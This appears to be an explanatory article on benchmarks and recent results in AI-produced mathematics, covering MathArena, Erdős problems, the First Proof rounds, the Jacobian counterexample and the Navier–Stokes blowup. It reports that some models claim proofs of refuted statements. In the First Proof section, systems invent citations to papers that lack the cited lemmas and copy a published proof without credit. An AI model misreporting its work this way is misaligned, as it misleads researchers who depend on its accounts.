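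Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, prompts models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any supposed proof must therefore be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model claims to have one. The grader, also a model, agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

These figures do not show that a model can find a subtle gap in a long proof of a true theorem. Dekoninck and colleagues still think model graders may be biased on difficult proofs, for instance toward solutions written by the same model, so they use Lean for research-level proofs.

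### Saturation and a moving test

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a saturation index that is based on the scores of the top five models and runs from 0 to 1, with 0.7 or more counting as high. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated by this index. A benchmark with errors can saturate below 100 percent, and the errors in the first version of FrontierMath could have kept even a perfect model well below that score.

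FrontierMath saturated faster than its makers expected. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record for Tiers 1 to 3 with 50 percent, they thought saturation would take another year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Manrique and colleagues note that by October 2026 the maintainers considered Tier 4 saturated.

MathArena deals with saturation by replacing its questions. It has retired all its competition benchmarks, including the US olympiad and the Putnam Competition, and now uses three tests based on recent papers. ArXivMath requires a final answer, BrokenArXiv presents the false claims described above, and ArXivLean requires a formal proof. The first two normally have new editions every month, while ArXivLean has one every quarter because formalizing the statements is expensive.

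Regular replacement also limits contamination. The researchers compared each model's scores on papers from before and after its release and found them almost always very consistent.

Each edition of ArXivMath begins with a language model that screens abstracts and rejects about 95 percent of papers. The model then extracts a question and an answer from each remaining paper and checks them before a person reviews the result. An edition takes about $100 of model use and a day of human work. When the questions started to become too easy for models in August 2026, the researchers changed the selection to favor open questions that a paper had just answered. Of the 57 questions in that month's edition, 25 came from such papers.

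The latest scores in the paper are as follows.

| Model | ArXivMath, October 2026 | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

BrokenArXiv gives a model three points for identifying a claim as false, two for reporting that it has no proof, and none for claiming to have one. A model that always reported having no proof would score 66.7 percent. Gemini 4 Argon ranked second of the four models on final answers but scored far below 66.7 percent on BrokenArXiv, so a high final-answer score does not guarantee that a model's proofs can be trusted. Some models now answer accurately and also flag what they cannot prove. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement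 in 168 responses, and it labeled all 13 of its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses.

### What a high score predicts

Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between 28 models' scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4. A language model drafts the questions for ArXivMath, while mathematicians wrote those for FrontierMath, so the correlation is good evidence that the automated method does not distort the results much. It is weaker evidence about models' ability to do research, because both tests ask for short answers. Newer models are also better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will tend to correlate when the sample mixes old and new models.

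High benchmark scores have at least coincided with new results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, alongside a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. A model that failed most Tier 4 problems would have been much less likely to find such a proof.

But someone has already chosen each benchmark question, stated it precisely and made sure that it has a reachable answer, work that researchers have to do themselves. For ArXivLean, a reviewer keeps only theorems whose proofs can reasonably be formalized, and without this step models score near zero. Dekoninck and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests leave out forming conjectures, explaining ideas and working with a mathematician over many exchanges.

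In a small experiment on choosing and explaining a topic, four AI agents each had 48 hours and $500 to write a post for the MathArena blog. The agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which did best on most of the mathematics tests, wrote technically strong posts that a general reader could not follow. Only the Claude Opus agent's post was highly relevant and offered new insights, and it still needed editing. Four posts are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a model's skill at solving set problems is a poor predictor of how well it does the rest of a researcher's work.

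Burnham thinks the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. It called for text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours and are still beyond AI. He suggests that mathematics benchmarks can keep the easy grading but drop the requirement that people already know the answer.

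## Tests on unsolved and unpublished problems

A model cannot memorize or look up an answer that nobody has published, so in 2025 and 2026 evaluators began to use unsolved problems and problems whose solvers had not yet released their proofs. Unsolved problems are also attractive because a correct solution is new mathematics.

Grading is harder without a stored answer. Programs can still check proposed objects and formal proofs, but experts have to read informal proofs and repeat this work for every new system.

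Even a correct proof does not show how the system produced it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao treats the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template, with blanks for details such as the cost, the amount of human supervision, the field and the success rate. Announcements that AI has solved an open problem often omit some of these details.

### What "open" means for an Erdős problem

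Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of 1,105 problems were open on October 31, 2025.

According to that paper, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, not that anyone has tried hard to solve the problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that many of these problems stayed on the list because the literature was scattered or the wording was ambiguous.

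### The announcement of October 2025

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney came across problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a paper with the solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, who had just joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems. They also found partial results on ten others and corrected a misprint in the statement of another.

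Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Bloom objected that this was a serious misrepresentation. He had marked the problems as open because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still useful. Some papers that solve Erdős problems never mention Erdős, so searching for his name does not find them. Google's Gemini later traced the solution of problem 1089 to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had not realized that the remark settled the question.

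### Problem 728

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalized them in Lean. One of these, problem 728, had not been solved before. It asks when one product of factorials divides another (5 factorial, written 5!, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

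The Lean proof made this case much easier to judge than the October announcement, because the argument was known to be correct. But Lean checks only correctness, so mathematicians still had to search the literature for an earlier proof and decide how much the result mattered.

### Aletheia's search through 700 problems

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises informal proofs. Google's researchers ran it on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They used AI to discard most of the attempts and had experts review the rest.

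According to Google's paper on the project, the experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. For example, someone who asks for whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³ presumably wants positive ones, but a model that takes the question literally can answer 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

That left 13 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved five of them with apparently new arguments and that the other eight already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a later review, counts four new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include already published solutions and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

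Tao started a public web page that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, the page showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by searching the literature. By then, people were using the word "solution" for very different outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
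| Flawed proof | 137 of Aletheia's 200 graded candidates | A failed attempt |
| Correct answer to a misread question | 50 of the same 200 | Some skill at proof, but no progress on the problem |
| Published solution found | Problem 339 | Skill at searching the literature |
| New proof of a neglected problem | Problem 728 | Ability to apply known methods without a published solution |
| New proof of a problem that experts had studied for years | Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture | Ability to do research that specialists value |

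Some cases are hard to classify. Adamczewski points out that a proof that is new as a whole may still combine published ideas, and that experts may need a long time to decide how much of it is original.

### First Proof's informal first round

Evaluators can instead use questions that someone has already answered in private, so they know that each problem is solvable and roughly how hard it is. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, posted ten such questions from their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers.

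The mathematicians published encrypted answers and released the key about a week later. Anyone could take part, using any AI system and the internet. There was no formal grading. The organizers asked participants to share full transcripts but did not check how much people had helped the AI systems.

To guard against contamination, the team had first tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and required that these tests turn up no existing answer the authors had missed. They still missed one partial proof, which Hairer had posted on his website and forgotten. Participants found an archived copy.

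About five of OpenAI's ten proofs appeared to be correct. Aletheia seemed to have six correct proofs, though experts disagreed about one. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that the two systems together solved perhaps eight problems, at least partially. In the organizers' earlier tests, the best public models had solved two, and groups that combined public models during the week solved only one more.

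The gap may have been due to better models, better software around them or human help. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. Google said nobody intervened in Aletheia's work. The organizers could not verify either account.

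Checking the answers also took a lot of work. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models produced thousands of pages of garbage along with the correct proofs. The incorrect proofs overstated results from the literature or had a crucial mistake hidden in a long calculation.

### The second round and its referees

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran every system themselves and accepted only those built on publicly available models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours, with no human help. The human proofs of these problems were at most eight pages long.

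The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

Thirty experts graded the 39 proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written them. They could rate a proof as essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the grader would trust a specialist to fix it without a second review. Proofs passed if they were rated essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, so a correct proof passed even if its writing or citations were poor.

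Problem 3 shows why such grading takes judgment. Suppose we toss several coins that each land heads with probability p, and give them weights that add up to 1. On average, the total weight of the coins that land heads is p. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The value p = 0.4 fails because, with three coins of weight 1/3 each, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two land heads, which has probability 0.352.

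The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find that connection, but it showed that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and for a family of values that appeared to be new. Its answer passed, although it was incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a supposedly complete answer, but it relied on two lemmas attributed to papers that do not contain them, and the referees rejected it.

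The systems often invented support for their arguments. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 2, three systems adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Their proofs passed because they were correct, but two of the systems did not cite him at all, and one copied his terminology and even the letters he used as labels.

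Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether an AI system would pass. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months on Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work, and no system came close to solving it. The best AI result was ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5, on an equation with random noise. The proof took a different approach from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result.

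### The third round

The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that submitting no answer would score better than submitting a wrong one. Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and how well the answer credited earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

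| System | Correct in round 2 | Correct in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | – |
| Momus | 1 | – |
| MerLean | – | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | – | 3 |
| Humanize | – | 0 |

ProofCouncil submitted only nine proofs in round 2 because errors at OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to Problem 6. Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems in round 3 and was right on three of the five it attempted. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's proofs contained major errors.

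With ten problems per round, a rise from five to seven could be luck, and the problems and grading rules also changed. Stronger evidence of progress is that every problem in round 3 was solved by at least one system, whereas three problems in round 2 went unsolved. Costs also fell between the two rounds, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

The solutions' writing improved less than their correctness. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

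### Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* is an open-source collection of open problems stated in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) also describes fixed subsets of it for testing AI systems. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for instance, says that 4/n is a sum of three different unit fractions for every whole number n above 2. For n = 5, one solution is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean, the conjecture can take the following form:

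```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

A solver has to replace `sorry` with a proof, or prove the negation. The symbol ℚ makes Lean use fractions, so that 4/5 does not round down to 0.

According to Adamczewski, researchers ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the collection, and it resolved nine. These nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously solved four of them. Problem 741 shows why the count is uncertain. It concerns the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, while a third remained open.

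### Epoch AI's open problems

Epoch AI took another approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026. Each solution is an object that a program can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding such a table is very hard, but a computer can quickly check one by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

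Like any construction search, this format excludes most open problems, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski reports that Epoch AI expects 10 to 40 percent of its problems to be unsolvable because no suitable object exists. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

Deciding who solved a problem was difficult too. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for open problems shows how its rules for assigning credit changed. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. The day before, it had credited people with a problem about the Mathieu group M23 because the solvers said they could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably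 not have solved without AI, and applied it to several.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a problem from the mathematician Will Brian, who had failed to solve it several times and planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI later decided the problem was not notable enough and dropped it.

In September 2026, Epoch AI and Bloom released FrontierMath Erdős, which avoids the need for a checkable object by requiring a Lean proof or disproof. From the 652 Erdős problems then open, Bloom selected 68 conjectures whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

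With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

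### Selection effects

The first problems AI solved were not typical of those on Bloom's list. Bloom considers the list a poor yardstick because its problems differ enormously in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of those AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. The count of solved problems can therefore rise because someone has finally paid attention to the easy ones. Bloom makes an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

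Selective reporting adds a second bias. Adamczewski quotes Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not", so the number of attempts is unknown. If 20 teams each tried 50 problems and published only their successes, readers who saw ten solutions could not tell that there had been 1,000 attempts. OpenAI did disclose a total for its October 2026 release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at 372 results from about 4,000 problems.

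First Proof has a bias in the opposite direction. In the second round, its organizers tried each candidate problem on several models beforehand and kept ten that none of them solved. The score of seven out of ten may therefore understate how often AI could prove an ordinary lemma from a mathematician's work. But the problems all had short proofs, which makes them easier than much of research. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to avoid hand-picking by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures.

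Repeated attempts on FrontierMath Erdős show how much a model's score depends on the choice of problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but it resolved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts, two to five at each.

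## Well-known conjectures settled with AI, May to September 2026

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved in early 2026 had received little attention from experts, but between May and September AI settled three questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It did so by producing three examples: a set of points, a polynomial map and a fluid flow.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbors and each pair belongs to two points.

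A finer grid gives more pairs. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each interior point of a grid with spacing 1/5 has 12 others at distance 1, which makes nearly 6n pairs when n is large. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, there are fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. The best upper bound, from 1984, is roughly n^(4/3).

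On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed δ > 0, infinitely many values of n allow at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

The proof treats points as complex numbers, so (3/5, 4/5) becomes (3 + 4i)/5. This number has absolute value 1, so adding it to a grid point moves the point by one unit. It comes from factoring 5 in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. Other primes give more steps of length 1, but each also requires a finer grid. Because the primes keep getting larger, the number of points grows much faster than the number of steps.

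The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Extend the Gaussian integers with further numbers, such as √5 and √13, to get number systems whose size, f, can grow without limit.
2. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into 2f prime factors (strictly speaking, prime ideals) in each system. The many ways of combining these factors give exponentially many numbers of absolute value 1.
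3. Collect the numbers in the system that have a fixed denominator and stay within a fixed size limit, and plot them in the plane. There are at most A^f of them, for some constant A.
4. Join the points that differ by one of the numbers from step 2. On average, each point has at least B^f partners at distance 1, for a constant B greater than 1.

If there are n points, B^f is at least n^(log B / log A). With A = 1,000 and B = 2, for example, there would be roughly n^1.1 pairs. The exponent stays the same as f grows, which contradicts the conjecture.

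Keeping A and B constant is the difficult part, because elements are usually sparser in larger number systems. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich yields an infinite sequence of number systems in which the elements do not become sparser. Number theorists knew the theorem well and had used such sequences to build codes and sphere packings. Nobody had used them to disprove Erdős's conjecture, partly because most experts believed the conjecture was true.

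OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose one that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

OpenAI showed the proof to outside mathematicians before announcing it. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, checked it and wrote their own simpler version. The model's proof balanced many primes against the size of the number system, but Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. The numbers chosen in the simplified proof give an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin obtained a much larger exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance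 problem* (Senger, 2026) gives his value as 1.014114, still far below 4/3.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two later formal proofs in Lean, one of 14,831 lines and another, by Aleph Prover, of about 33,000. Both assume the same two published theorems about number fields, and Lean has checked the rest.

The result changed expert opinion about both geometry and AI. Alon, who had heard Erdős mention the problem many times, found the answer surprising. Earlier work had suggested the conjecture was true by showing that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, since number theory had proved more useful to the field than they had suspected. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt as calling it the first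 autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point to one whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. For example, (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) ↦ (x − y², y), which is also a polynomial map. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its partial derivatives. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is invertible near that point, so different points nearby have different images.

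The Jacobian conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. In one dimension this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions:

```
F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
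F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To refute the conjecture, it is enough to find two points with the same image and show that the determinant is constant. The point (0, 0, −1/4) clearly goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

```
F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0
```

This is the same image. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes there.

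A computer algebra system can expand the determinant at once, but a change of variables makes it possible by hand. For x ≠ 0, let r = 1/x, s = y + 1/x and w = F₃. Substituting these into the formulas gives

```
F₁ = s² + rs − s³w
F₂ = 4s + 2r − 3s²w
F₃ = w
```

By the chain rule, the determinant is the product of two simpler ones. The determinant of the derivatives of F₁, F₂ and F₃ with respect to s, r and w is 2(2s + r − 3s²w) − s(4 − 6sw) = 2r. The determinant of the derivatives of s, r and w with respect to x, y and z is −x. Since r = 1/x, the product is 2r × (−x) = −2 wherever x is not zero. The original determinant is a polynomial, so it must also equal −2 where x is zero.

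The map also settles every higher dimension, because the extra coordinates can be left unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open a day later, when Tao (2026) discussed the result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 nonconstant coefficients, all of which must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Tao concluded from this kind of count that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

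Tao uses "digestion" to mean turning a correct result into an explanation that people can use. He explains this result by multiplying polynomials. A typical cubic has three different roots, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into (t − 1) and (t² − 5t + 6), or with t − 2 or t − 3 as the linear factor. The map that takes such a pair to its product therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear factor's root is not also a root of the quadratic, it stays clear which root belongs to which factor when the cubic changes slightly, so the map is invertible near that pair even though it is not invertible overall.

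The pairs have five coefficients in total, but the conjecture concerns maps from three-dimensional space to itself, so Tao imposes two conditions. One ensures that the two factors have no root in common, and the other fixes a coefficient of the product. The set of remaining pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space under polynomial changes of variable. Tao proves this by calculation and says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

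Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. They verified the map in Isabelle, and others had checked it in Lean on the day of the announcement, so no panel of experts was needed. In the post *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a mathematician who had set the conjecture as homework in 2018 gave short Mathematica code for the check and now expected machines to solve other highly regarded problems too.

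### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In three dimensions, for a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The condition div u = 0 says that no fluid piles up anywhere. Viscosity, or internal friction, smooths out differences in speed. The question is whether it always does so fast enough.

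A solution blows up in finite time if it starts smoothly and then becomes infinite at a definite time. For example, the solution of y′ = y² with y = 1 at time 0 is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. In a fluid, the speed would grow without bound, which cannot happen in nature.

The Clay Mathematics Institute named this problem in 2000 as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

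| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
| B | Repeating (periodic) | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | Some smooth start and force have no smooth solution for all time |
| D | Repeating (periodic) | Smooth | Some smooth start and force have no smooth solution for all time |

A smooth force has no jumps or spikes in space or time, and neither do its derivatives of any order. Without this requirement, statement C would be easy to prove, because one could choose any incompressible flow that blows up, substitute it into the equations and define the force as whatever is needed to balance them. That force would normally become infinite too, so the difficulty is to find a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

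### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's system proved C and D. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a smooth force sets a fluid in motion from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and pushes fluid out along its axis, so the core becomes thinner, shorter and faster. Fluid tends to spin faster as it moves inward, like a skater pulling in their arms, while viscosity carries some of the spin back out.

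If τ is the time left until the blowup, the core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the speed rises slightly more than a hundredfold. The core's energy still falls, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. The energy is proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h), so it drops by a factor of between about 75 and 100.

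The core does not fit smoothly onto the slower fluid around it. In the ring between them, the equations would balance only with a force that becomes infinite. The proof therefore adds small ripples to the ring. They draw energy from the difference in speed between neighboring layers, grow for a while, and then die away through viscosity. Meanwhile, they carry momentum, and their pattern makes this transport cancel the infinite part of the required force. The ripples become finer as the blowup approaches. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth even when the speed becomes infinite.

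### Ten thousand agents and several million dollars

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they started running the model on all the open ones. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statement A or B of the official problem, which say that smooth solutions always exist, and others tried to prove C or D, which say that they can fail to exist.

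The researchers also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup that occurs without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and partway through it switched to a further trained version of the model.

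A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

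People chose the problems, wrote prompts (partly with Codex) and decided where to concentrate the agents. Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. OpenAI published the Lean code, which anyone can run, and a paper of more than 160 pages. The company does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute would in any case require general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication.

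### Alpöge and Buckmaster's results

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement on September 8, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three related results. They proved blowup with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations and for two simpler models, one of fluid in a porous material and one of flow driven by buoyancy. Lean had verified the proofs.

Their method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes it as building a solution in stages. Each stage adds a finer ripple that appears close to the time of the blowup and makes the flow more extreme. In the limit, the flow becomes infinite.

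Each ripple also changes the force slightly, and the sum of these changes must be smooth. A ripple of height a and frequency N has a slope of about aN, and each further derivative multiplies this by N. The changes to the force must therefore shrink faster than any power of N grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained blowup for a version of the Euler equations by 2023, but only with a rough force.

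Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on the problem for about a year with Claude and Codex. The breakthrough came on August 15, and Lean confirmed it a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read. They decided to publish early, while still rewriting it, because OpenAI had heard about their progress.

### The credit dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing rumors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was curious whether its own could. The rumor was wrong, as Alpöge and Buckmaster had instead solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. Buckmaster says they collaborated personally, without official involvement from Anthropic.

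Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about where OpenAI got its approach. Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI told him that its proof used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to use one. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by totally different means but used a method similar to the pair's for Navier–Stokes.

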